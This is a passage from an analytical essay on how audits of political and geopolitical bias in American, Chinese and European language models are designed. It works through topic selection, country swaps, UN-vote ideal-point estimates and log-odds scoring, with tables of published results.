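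Aleph Alpha also found the Party line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model made by the American company Nvidia. It attributes this to about 3,500 training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Those make up less than 0.04% of the 9.3 million training examples, so the explanation needs to be tested by experiment. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) similarly found that some Chinese models retained "Chinese political correctness" after Japanese companies retrained them. An audit that examines only models with Chinese names will miss such cases.

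The same weakness affects any audit that uses a Western model as its baseline. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open-Source LLMs* used Mistral as its "unbiased" control, so it rated other models as biased to the extent that they differed from Mistral. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, has since put questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan to models that European companies offer, collecting more than 4,400 answers. When asked in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium denied their existence in 69 of 70 answers. It never did so in French or English, and American models did so in 2 of 138 answers. The earlier audit may have used a different Mistral model, but the result shows the danger of assuming that a model is neutral because of where it comes from. Mendès France, who is French, gave a French company's model the same test as Chinese models,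 which few auditors do.

The broadest recent test still looks for bias in only one direction, towards China. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports on work by the evaluation company Vals AI. The main chart shows ten Chinese models, 11 American ones and four from other countries, all of which answered hundreds of questions relating to China. Some Chinese models strongly criticised their government, and some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated Party narratives. Apart from DeepSeek's latest model, recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, and often endorsed official positions instead.

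Vals AI scored answers from −1, the least pro-China, to +1. An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority on a question of values, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Stating this perspective openly is better than hiding it, but the scale cannot distinguish fair criticism of China from unfair criticism, because both lower the score. A model that invented Chinese atrocities could be rated the least biased. An audit of pro-American bias would need its own scale, and its designers would have to decide whether to define praise of the US government from a Western liberal perspective or a Chinese one.

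In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Fifteen took measurably different positions depending on the language. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and Taiwan has a more direct stake in these tests than most countries. That is no reason to reject the result, but readers may want to know who chose the questions, as they would if a member of China's legislature published a similar study.

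### What American companies test at home

OpenAI and Anthropic both published political-bias evaluations in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the main American parties and from prominent cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions of a question, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge model scored each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors.

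Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* uses pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as a request to argue for a policy and a request to argue against it. It has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the judge, and Anthropic checked its scores against those of other models, including GPT-5. The main score is the share of pairs that a model handled even-handedly:

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
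|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Every model in the comparison is American. Anthropic acknowledges that the evaluation concentrates on US politics and does not cover other countries.

Paired tests seem to overlook the views that both American parties share. Suppose a model's sympathy for a position has a part *c* that suits both parties and a part *d* that favours the left. A left-wing request then gets *c* + *d* and a right-wing request gets *c* − *d*. The test measures the difference, 2*d*, so the shared part cancels out, however large it is.

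For example, Democrats and Republicans broadly regard China as a strategic rival and American naval patrols in the South China Sea as lawful. If a Democrat and a Republican asked for opposing essays on whether to increase the patrols, a model could write two equally good essays that both assume the patrols are legal, and receive full marks for even-handedness. A Chinese or Vietnamese reader might notice the assumption immediately.

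OpenAI's method is less exposed to this problem because it also scores each answer individually. A model that presented an opinion as its own would lose marks even if both parties shared that opinion. The method is limited more by its questions, which cover only topics that divide Americans or at least feature in their politics. The questions therefore seldom raise positions that neither party disputes, including some that a foreign government would choose first when auditing an American model.

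These are reasonable tests for the companies' main purpose, since American users complain about partisan bias and the federal rules on "ideological neutrality" also concern it. But the two kinds of result are hard to compare, because Claude's 95% measures balance between American parties and Kimi's 26% measures agreement with a foreign government. Claude has no published CAISI score for agreement with Washington, and Kimi has no score in Anthropic's comparison for even-handedness between Democrats and Republicans.

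Academic researchers have examined American models for favouritism towards governments. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries, part of the research by Waight and colleagues. The researchers asked the model about each country's politics in English and in the country's own language, and counted how often the answer in the country's own language was more favourable to those in power. This happened more often for countries with less open media. The study included only countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the language live. The United States did not qualify because far too many English speakers live elsewhere, and English was also the standard of comparison. The audit therefore covers how an American model treats foreign governments such as Vietnam's, but not how it treats the US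 government.

### Chinese tests of loyalty

Chinese developers commonly report scores on two exams for language models, C-Eval and CMMLU. According to the China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025), researchers at Chinese universities seem to have created them from real exam papers found online. Most of the questions cover ordinary subjects such as history, literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules, but C-Eval also includes some from a compulsory university course on ideology. One item is about the source of Hong Kong's "high degree of autonomy", and the answer marked correct is authorisation by the central government. In another, from a mock civil service exam, the model must choose the line of reasoning that exposes the flaw in an argument made by "Taiwan independence elements".

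The creators make a fair argument for having their own exams, which is that English-language tests favour the knowledge of the countries that produce them. MMLU, the American exam on which CMMLU is modelled, has a section on US foreign policy, for example. But replacing American assumptions with the Party's does not make a test neutral.

On ideology, C-Eval and CAISI's measure both check only for agreement with the Party line, but C-Eval rewards it while CAISI's counts it against a model. C-Eval is also a poor test of loyalty, since in its own results ChatGPT did better on the Party ideology sections than a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. ChatGPT could presumably predict which answer a Chinese examiner wanted, as a foreign student of Chinese politics could. The exams have no legal force, and the China Media Project cites a claim on a Chinese forum that developers can easily cheat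 on C-Eval.

The tests that matter legally come before a model's public launch. TC260's 2024 safety requirements tell developers to build one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. This may help explain why Ozerov found that recent Chinese models endorse official positions more often than they refuse to answer.

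Developers in China must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration that the internet regulator requires before launch.

Other state-linked tests also concentrate on Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises the work of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. In July 2025 the academy reported risk ratings for 15 models, all from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two high-risk. In a separate test with the company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive categories" and called this a new type of content security risk. The summary does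 not define those categories, so they may not all be political.

None of these Chinese tests measures whether an American model favours Washington. The Chinese regulator has little practical need for such a test, because ChatGPT and Claude are not offered to the public in China. It wants to know whether domestic models stay within the Party's limits. The American government worries that these same models do, so a model that moved closer to the Party line would be more acceptable to Beijing and less acceptable to Washington.

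### Audits that can find favouritism in either direction

A few studies use a measure that could reveal bias in any country's model. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, had four models rate six world leaders on a five-point scale for their handling of the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Grok, DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The leaders included Xi, Trump, Biden and Macron, so each model could favour at least one leader from its own country. The table compares this design with the main audits above.

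| Audit | Models tested | What counts as bias | Counterpart for the other country | Languages | Who or what scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, US government (Kimi test) | Four Chinese, one American | Agreement with Party talking points | None reported | English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic | List of Party narratives |
| Huang and colleagues, Taiwan | One Chinese, one American | Chinese propaganda, anti-US sentiment | None | Simplified and Traditional Chinese, English | GPT-4o, with one person checking a sample |
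| Lin and Sadeghi, NewsGuard, US | Five Chinese on ten claims, ten Western on two | Repeating false pro-China claims or not answering | None | English, Mandarin | NewsGuard, using its own fact-checks |
| Aleph Alpha, Germany, as reported by Jarvis AI | Six Chinese, plus American and French models | Party line, evasion or refusal | None reported | Not reported | Automatic scorer |
| OpenAI, US | Its own | Five faults in answers on US politics | Between US parties only | English | Judge model |
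| Anthropic, US | Its own and four other American models | Unequal help for opposing sides | Between US parties only | English | Claude, checked against other models |
| C-Eval, China, as reported by China Media Project | Chinese models and ChatGPT | Ideology sections mark departures from the official answer as wrong | None | Chinese | Multiple-choice key |
| *Do language models favor their home countries?* | Two American, one Chinese, one French | Higher ratings for some leaders and countries | Yes | English, Simplified and Traditional Chinese | The models' own ratings |

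In the two-way design, DeepSeek rated Xi significantly higher than the other three models did, especially in Simplified Chinese. A one-way measure would also have detected this. But DeepSeek rated Macron above Xi and gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan, and Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. All four models were positive about Biden and negative about Trump, so the American models did not simply favour whoever led the United States. As a group, the models preferred Western countries to Russia and China.

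DeepSeek therefore favours Xi only relative to other models. An auditor who compares models will find that DeepSeek leans towards China, while one who looks only at its ratings will find that it leans towards the West. Both findings are true, so an audit that reports only one is misleading. The study uses the kind of direct questionnaire that Buyl and colleagues chose to avoid. It also measures only how favourably models view leaders and countries, so a model could rate Xi poorly and still give Beijing's account of Taiwan.

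Another approach is to score a tendency that isn't tied to either government's positions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has a benchmark that tests how readily models recommend force and escalation in foreign policy crises. After an earlier round covering American, French and Chinese models, CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* applied the benchmark to DeepSeek-V3 and found that it leaned towards hawkish advice. An American model that recommended escalation just as readily would get the same score, and the researchers wouldn't need a list of either country's talking points to calculate it.

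## Choosing questions that both countries would put to each other

Even a measure that can detect favouritism towards either country will give a skewed result if the auditor's questions are skewed. Auditors can write their own list of topics, take topics from what each country's press publishes about the other, or use the agenda of an international body such as the United Nations, and this choice can determine much of the result.

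### How the topic list fixes the result

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, give the clearest figures in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. They put one proposition on each of seven topics to five American models, five Chinese models and France's Mistral, in English and Mandarin. The models answered on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which the researchers converted to scores from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American). They also asked each proposition in reverse, so a model that agreed with everything would average zero.

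| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar dominance and the BRICS countries | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road, China's overseas building programme | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |

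An auditor who asked only about the dollar and trade would report an average gap of 0.26 between the two countries' models. Asking the same models only about Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea would give a gap of 1.25, almost five times as large. The dollar question alone would make the American models look pro-China, and the technology question alone would make the Chinese models look neutral.

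Because each topic has only one proposition, some of this variation may come from the wording. The Taiwan proposition is that a formal American commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. Agreement apparently counts as pro-American, but the US has avoided such a commitment for decades, so a model's disagreement might reflect US policy.

A different list can make the gap between countries almost disappear. For *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues took their topics from what people ask chatbots. From 1.77 million opening messages, they kept about 32,000 English ones on political matters, grouped similar messages and extracted 212 issues by hand, ranging from cryptocurrency regulation to the Yugoslav Wars. When they used neutrally worded prompts to request texts on these issues, every model had a clear default stance on at least 70%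 of them, and the stances of the American models and Alibaba's Qwen were strikingly similar. They found the same similarity among ten models in the version they published in 2026. But English-speaking users determined what was on the list, and probably few of their requests touched on a claim that Beijing polices, so an auditor who relied on it might underestimate how much a model's country matters.

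Most audits of Chinese models start from the auditor's own list of questions, as Pan and Xu's did. CAISI's DeepSeek test used 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. This is an efficient way to look for censorship, because the auditor can go straight to subjects Chinese authorities restrict, but it is a poor way to compare countries unless the list also includes mirror questions.

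Washington and Beijing have both published reports for years criticizing human rights in the other's country. Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, tested GPT models in Chinese and English on a few hundred items from government human rights reports, and found that the models' answers in the two languages were inconsistent more often on Chinese issues than on American ones. A list like this includes the rival's accusations, but Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, object that the items share one declarative style, unlike the way people write to chatbots. They also wanted topics from sources other than official reports.

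### Taking topics from both countries' press

Lim and Röttger collected 13,374 news articles and used software to group them by content. They chose 30 issues about China and 30 about the United States from these groups, looking for relevance, diversity and a range of perspectives.

The researchers describe the source of these issues in two incompatible ways. In one passage, they write that American outlets supplied the US issues and Chinese outlets the China issues, but in the captions to the lists they write the opposite. The captions must be right, because the researchers searched the American outlets for "China" and the Chinese outlets for "U.S.", which gave them 6,382 American articles about China and 6,992 Chinese articles about the United States. They also had to translate the China issues into Chinese and the US issues into English. In effect, each country's journalists chose the questions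 about the other country.

Topics from the American outlets included the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet, the fentanyl trade, cyber-espionage and censorship of entertainment, along with milder subjects such as sports diplomacy and competition between Apple and Huawei. Topics from the Chinese outlets included gun violence, the US role in the Gaza war, the plan to annex Greenland and Boeing's safety failures, as well as economic cooperation, youth exchanges and panda diplomacy.

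The American outlets are more independent than the Chinese ones. The American articles came from seven organisations, including NPR and Fox News, and covered three years. The Chinese articles covered one year and came through China.org.cn, a state portal whose sources include the official news agency Xinhua. The list of US issues, which came from the Chinese articles, is therefore closer to a government's agenda than the list of China issues is. An auditor who wants to include Beijing's complaints may not mind, but ordinary Chinese readers might have chosen other subjects.

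To turn the issues into requests, Lim and Röttger borrowed 100 templates from *IssueBench*, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X", and translated them into Chinese. They worded each issue neutrally, favourably and critically. With 60 issues, 100 templates, three wordings and two languages, each model received 36,000 prompts. The appendix reports 12,000 responses per model, the number for a single wording, so the published results probably use only the neutral wording.

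The models were GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama-3.3 from the United States, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 from China. All four are now old, so their results are more useful for showing how the method works than for judging current products. A judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each response as wholly favourable to the issue, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly critical, wholly critical or a refusal.

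Refusals were rare overall but clustered on a few issues. The Chinese models refused about 21% of requests to write about Chinese foreign surveillance, compared with 1.5% for the American models. The American models' highest refusal rate was 15%, on requests about Donald Trump's outreach to China before his second term. The Chinese models refused 10% of those requests.

### Net stance, worked through

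Net stance is the share of favourable answers minus the share of critical ones. Lim and Röttger publish the shares needed to calculate it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote in English about US issues, 22.1% of its texts were favourable (10.2% wholly and 11.9% mostly) and 10.5% were critical (2.6% wholly and 7.9% mostly). Its net stance on US issues was therefore +11.6 points.

On China issues, 11.2% of its texts were favourable and 33.4% critical, for a net stance of −22.2. Subtracting this from the US figure of 11.6 gives +33.8. A positive difference means the model wrote more favourably about the US list than about the China list.

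| Model and language | Net stance, US issues | Net stance, China issues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, English | +11.6 | −22.2 | +33.8 |
| Llama-3.3, English | +3.1 | −27.8 | +30.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | −5.5 | −18.0 | +12.5 |
| Qwen-3, English | −5.8 | −14.3 | +8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | +19.0 | +13.4 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3.3, Chinese | +8.0 | −10.6 | +18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Chinese | −13.6 | +23.2 | −36.8 |
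| Qwen-3, Chinese | −16.1 | +28.2 | −44.3 |

In English, all four models were more favourable on the US list. In Chinese, the two Chinese models shifted heavily towards the China list, while the American models still favoured the US list, but by smaller margins.

A China-only audit would have produced only the middle column of figures. In English, it would have found the Chinese models about 9 points softer on China than the American ones. The two groups differ by a further 13 points on US issues, so the audit would have missed more than half of the total difference. It would also have missed more than half in Chinese, where the groups differ by about 24 points on China issues and 28 on US issues.

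The middle column can also mislead about a single model. In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini scored +13.4 on China issues and +19.0 on US issues, so it wrote favourably about both countries' issues, and slightly more so about America's. The China score alone would look like a lean towards Beijing.

### Why gaps mean more than levels

DeepSeek's +12.5 in English does not show that it prefers the United States to China, because even a writer with no preference between them would probably score above zero. The list from the American press includes Xinjiang and cyber-espionage, while the list from the Chinese press includes pandas and youth exchanges.

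Suppose an impartial writer would score +20 on these lists, a number invented for illustration because nobody has measured it. Relative to that writer, GPT-4o-mini's +33.8 is a lean of 13.8 points towards the United States, and DeepSeek's +12.5 is a lean of 7.5 points towards China. The gap between the two models is 21.3 points whatever the impartial writer would score, because the uneven severity of the lists raises both models' scores by the same amount.

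This is why gaps between models are better evidence than levels when the auditor has not matched the issues for severity. This assumes, though, that severity affects every model equally, which is only roughly true. Lim and Röttger compared the models' mixes of stances issue by issue, using a measure of divergence that is zero when two mixes are identical. The divergence between American and Chinese models was 0.467 on the treatment of Uyghurs and 0.414 on Tibet, but 0.012 on China's humanitarian aid.

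The issues of the Uyghurs and Tibet account for much of the result. The divergence by country of origin averages 0.083 over the 30 China issues, compared with 0.058 over the 30 US issues. Without those two issues, the China average falls to 0.057. An auditor who reports one average should also report how much it changes when each issue is left out, even though a reader could fairly say that these are exactly the subjects on which a Chinese model's politics should count.

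The effect of language also depends on which issues are on the list. On the China issues, switching between English and Chinese changed the answers more than switching between American and Chinese models did, with average divergences of 0.109 and 0.083. On the US issues, switching models had the larger effect, at 0.058 compared with 0.044 for language. Lim and Röttger report that language had the larger effect overall, but the result might have been the opposite in an audit with more US issues.

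Another weakness of the net-stance figures is that a text can favour an issue without favouring the country it is listed under. One of the "US issues" is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and a text that welcomes this counts as favourable in the US column. So does a text that welcomes the resumed summit of China, Japan and South Korea, which the Chinese models supported more than the American ones did. Similarly, a text that supports American restrictions on Chinese drones counts as favourable on a China issue.

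Such items probably make the gap between the two groups of models look smaller than it is. Guey and colleagues avoid the problem by deciding which answer is pro-American for each topic before combining the scores. Lim and Röttger's responses could be rescored in the same way, and the few issues with no clear direction, such as the pandas, could be left out of the total.

### Borrowing the agenda of the United Nations

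An auditor who distrusts both countries' choices might look for a list that neither controls. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, used resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. He took all 5,555 resolutions that the Assembly adopted by a recorded, divided vote in regular sessions between 1946 and 2025. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek each "voted" on every resolution.

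Each prompt contained the full text of a resolution, with its title and date, but not how any country had voted. Chupilkin told the models to judge only the substance, not to assume that they represented any country, and to answer only "support", "abstain" or "oppose". He asked in English and recorded one answer per resolution.

The simplest way to compare a model with a country is to score how often they agree. Chupilkin scores each pair of votes 1 if they match, 0.75 if only one is an abstention, and 0 if they are opposite. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China), China has the highest average scores with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini for the years since 2001, between 0.84 and 0.89. But China supported 85% of the resolutions, so any respondent that usually votes yes will tend to score high with it.

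Political scientists developed ideal-point estimation partly to deal with this problem. The method places every voter at a point on a line, written θ, and gives each resolution a number, β, for how strongly it separates voters at the two ends. A voter's inclination to support a resolution is

Z = βθ + ε

where ε is random variation. Every resolution also has two cut-points. The voter supports it if Z is above the upper one, opposes it if Z is below the lower one, and abstains in between.

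Suppose an invented resolution has β = −1 and cut-points at −1.5 and −0.5. A country at θ = +2.2, roughly where the United States sits on Chupilkin's scale, would oppose it about 76% of the time and support it 4% of the time. A country at 0 would support it 69% of the time. If β were 0, every country would have the same chance of voting yes, and its vote would give no information about its position. Routine resolutions that countries across the scale support therefore add little information about where each country sits.

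The software starts with the known votes and searches for the positions, β values and cut-points that best account for them. Chupilkin combined 841,403 votes by countries with 22,220 by the models. He assumed that positions shift gradually from one session to the next, and used resolutions that recur over the years to keep the scale comparable. Political scientists usually interpret a country's position on the line as its attitude to the US-led international order.

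| Model | Resolutions supported, 1946–2025 | Average position, 2001–2025 | Closest permanent member (distance) | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | −0.167 | Russia (0.248) | 2.411 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | −0.025 | Russia (0.144) | 2.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | +0.240 | Russia (0.182) | 2.005 |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | +0.785 | France (0.408) | 1.459 |

On this measure, the three American models are closest to Russia, the Chinese model is closest to France, and all four are farthest from the United States. Chupilkin repeated the analysis with an older set of country votes and the original version of the method, and each model was still closest to the same country. The finding is strong evidence against assuming that a model will reproduce its own government's foreign policy.

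It is much weaker evidence that GPT-5 sympathises with Moscow. In 2020, 187 countries voted for a resolution on the right to food and two, including the United States, voted against. All four models supported it, along with a resolution against an arms race in space whose preamble welcomes a draft treaty by China and Russia. A government votes on the whole resolution, including the reference to a treaty it does not want to sign, whereas a model that has to answer in one word may simply approve of keeping weapons out of space. Chupilkin suggests this too, and adds that a single line can hide large differences, for instance over Ukraine.

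### What an agenda of adopted resolutions leaves out

The General Assembly's agenda is international but not neutral. The study includes only resolutions that the Assembly passed. On 2,104 of the 5,555, more than a third, the United States voted no while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union before it) voted yes. A respondent that supported every resolution without reading it would therefore disagree with the United States on all 2,104.

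GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions. It withheld support from only about 150 in 80 years of votes, which leaves little evidence of its political position. Its rate is less unusual than it sounds, since Mexico supported 92.6% and Indonesia 91.4%, but those countries have foreign policies that explain their votes. GPT-5 may only be reluctant to reject official language about peace and development, and the study cannot separate that habit from a political position.

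One check is to see whether a model's support drops on the 2,104 resolutions that divided Washington from Beijing and Moscow. The support rates on the remaining resolutions follow from Chupilkin's totals:

| Model | Support where the US opposed and China and Russia supported | Support on the other 3,451 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | about 98% | 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.4% | about 92% | 8 points |
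| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2% | about 86% | 20 points |
| DeepSeek | 36.1% | about 39% | 3 points |

GPT-5 supported resolutions most often and DeepSeek least often, but neither model's responses changed much on the resolutions that the United States opposed. DeepSeek opposed 47% of those resolutions, compared with 45% of the whole list. Its closeness to France may be due more to how often it opposes resolutions than to agreement with French positions. Claude's support fell the most on the resolutions that the United States opposed, but those resolutions also differ from the others in subject, so the drop doesn't show that Claude agrees with US objections.

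Chupilkin also does not report how the models voted on the reverse of the 2,104, resolutions that the United States supported and China and Russia opposed. The Assembly has adopted many of these, for instance on human rights in Iran and North Korea. Since GPT-5 withheld support from only about 67 resolutions outside the 2,104, it must have supported nearly all of this group too, unless the group is very small. If so, the model sided with Washington against Beijing and Moscow almost as readily as it did the reverse. Comparing a model's support across the two groups would cancel out a general tendency to vote yes, just as comparing two models cancels out the uneven severity of the press lists.

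### Building a list from more than one source

The press lists are the best starting point of the three for comparing home and rival models. They include complaints that an auditor would not think of or would prefer to avoid, and many subjects that people might ask a chatbot to write about. The UN list is better for testing how far a model departs from its own government, because it includes a record of what each government did. An auditor's own list is best for finding out whether a model censors a particular subject.

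The press lists need more work before they can support a claim about levels. People from both countries could rate the severity of each issue without seeing any model's answers, and the auditor could then pair issues with similar ratings. Cyber-espionage might be paired with American surveillance abroad, and pandas with sports diplomacy. If raters disagree along national lines, as they may about Xinjiang or Gaza, the auditor can calculate the result under each country's ratings and report both. For some subjects, the auditor can avoid matching issues by swapping the countries in an otherwise identical question, but many of the most important disputes, including Taiwan, have no second country to put in China's place.

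## Swapping the countries in otherwise identical questions

In a country swap, an auditor asks a model the same question twice, reversing the countries' roles the second time. Suppose an American military aircraft enters Chinese airspace and China shoots it down, killing the crew. Washington blames a navigation error, and Beijing says the intrusion was deliberate. The auditor asks which country acted more justifiably, then asks the same about a Chinese aircraft that the United States shoots down. The model has applied one rule to both countries if its answers favor the country defending its airspace both times, but not if they favor the United States both times.

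Swapping the countries solves the problem of uneven severity that limits the press lists. Both versions describe the same deaths and excuses, so an impartial model should show no overall preference for either country. The auditor only has to assume that the answer shouldn't depend on the country's name, and doesn't have to decide who was right about the airspace.

### What a country's name brings with it

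Country names carry information, however. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes the same problem in opinion research. When a survey calls an imaginary country a democracy, people also change their beliefs about where it is, so a difference in their answers may have little to do with democracy. A model may likewise infer more from "American aircraft" than the auditor intended. American surveillance planes routinely fly along China's coast, while Chinese ones seldom come near the American mainland, so a navigation error might be more believable in one version than the other.

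Dafoe and colleagues tested some remedies on people. Asking them to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Spelling out background details helped, but only with those details and closely related ones. An auditor who worries about the purpose of the flight can state it in both versions, but can't state every background detail.

Real events are even harder to swap, because the model's training data may include what happened. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of historical events along with two countries' views of each, and asked which view was correct. When each view was labelled with the right country, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B never rejected both the American and the Chinese view. When the researchers swapped the labels, it rejected both 66.7% of the time. They suggest the model was confused, but it may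 also have rejected both because neither country held the view attributed to it.

Most swaps therefore use invented events, which still have to be plausible. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the CSIS test of hawkish advice, turned 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions by filling in countries that fit. A land border dispute needs neighbours, for instance, and a blockade needs a navy. The models it tested, which are now old, often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. But in one published border scenario, China faces Russia and the United States faces Mexico. The opponent changes along with the country being advised, so comparing the advice to China and the United States there isn't a true swap.

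### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used swaps to find out whether a model's preference between countries appears before or after post-training. They tested the base model and the chat model from seven open-weight families: four Chinese, two American and one French. Each of their 79 scenarios has blanks for two countries, which they filled using 28 pairs of countries. The scenarios cover 13 types of dispute, from airspace incursions to export controls, and each type has versions in which the first country named is the aggressor and versions in which it is the defender.

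The models had to choose country A or country B. Instead of collecting written answers, Bladon and Bent read off the probability that each model assigned to the two letters as its next word, and converted these into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P(A) / P(B))

Equal probabilities give a score of zero. A score of +1 means odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. A score of +2.91 means odds of e²·⁹¹, or about 18 to 1, which is roughly a 95% chance of choosing one country and a 5% chance of choosing the other.

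They then averaged the scores from the two orders of the country names. Suppose a model scores +2.0 for China when China shoots down the aircraft and −1.0 for China when the aircraft is Chinese. The average, +0.5, is its lean towards China. A model whose answers depended only on who did what might score +1.5 and −1.5, which average zero. A tendency to choose the letter A also cancels out, because China is A in one version and B in the other.

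Each scenario also came with the opposite question, which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should then choose the other country. If it chooses China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording or the position of the names. Bladon and Bent dropped an early DeepSeek model for this reason.

The table gives the chat models' scores in English. A positive score means the model favoured China. The last column comes from a separate check in which the models explained their reasoning before choosing.

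| Chat model | Maker's country | Shift in post-training | Score | Score after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | Towards China | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | Towards China | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 | China | Towards China | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | Against China | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 | US | Against China | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | US | Against China | −1.01 | −4.65 |
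| Mistral 7B | France | Against China | −2.77 | −3.27 |

Qwen's base model scored −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Post-training multiplied its odds of siding with China by about 21; the paper's figure of 18 is the final odds, not the change. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Of the four Chinese models, all except Yi moved toward China, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it.

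How strongly Qwen favoured China depended heavily on the other country in the question. It favoured China over the United States by +4.34, or about 77 to 1, but over Indonesia by only +0.78, or about 2 to 1. As a group, politically charged subjects such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes did not produce a stronger preference than more routine ones.

China's real conduct can't fully explain this lean. Bladon and Bent repeated the test with invented countries, which have no history that could justify different ratings. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest (+0.88) and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest (−1.03), while Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral.

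The paper's headline example is Qwen, a Chinese model that favours China. Mistral's bias against China is almost as strong, with a score of −2.77, or odds of 16 to 1. When the models wrote an explanation before answering, Gemma and Mistral had the strongest biases, both against China, while Qwen's odds in China's favour fell to about 2 to 1. The results would have supported a headline about Western models' bias against China at least as well as one about Qwen.

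The paper also counts any movement against China by a Western model as movement in its maker's direction. This measures only movement against China, so it doesn't show that American models favour the United States. The Western models' bias against China was weakest when the other country was the United States, and Mistral's score for France in English was −1.46. The equivalent of the Qwen result would be how far Llama and Gemma moved towards the United States in post-training, which could be calculated from the same answers.

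### How much the result can support

The main results include only 31 of the 79 scenarios. Bladon and Bent kept a scenario if the two opposite questions produced opposite leanings in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. A threshold of 50%, about what random answers would achieve, keeps 75 scenarios, and a threshold of 90% keeps 18. Qwen's chat model scores +3.05 on those 18, so its result doesn't depend on the threshold. An auditor who asked only one of the two questions could not have identified the 48 scenarios that failed.

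Some models rarely chose A or B. In English, Mistral's chat model gave the two letters a combined probability of 9%, and its base model gave them 0.04%. Mistral's score of −2.77 therefore compares two small probabilities, though its similar score after explaining makes the lean more credible. Llama's chat model gave A and B a combined 55%.

Seven families are also too few to establish that models generally shift towards their makers' side. Six of the seven moved in the expected direction. If a coin toss decided each direction, a split at least this uneven, either way, would occur in 16 of the 128 possible outcomes (p = 0.125), which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032, which is below it. All the models have only 7 to 9 billion weights, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

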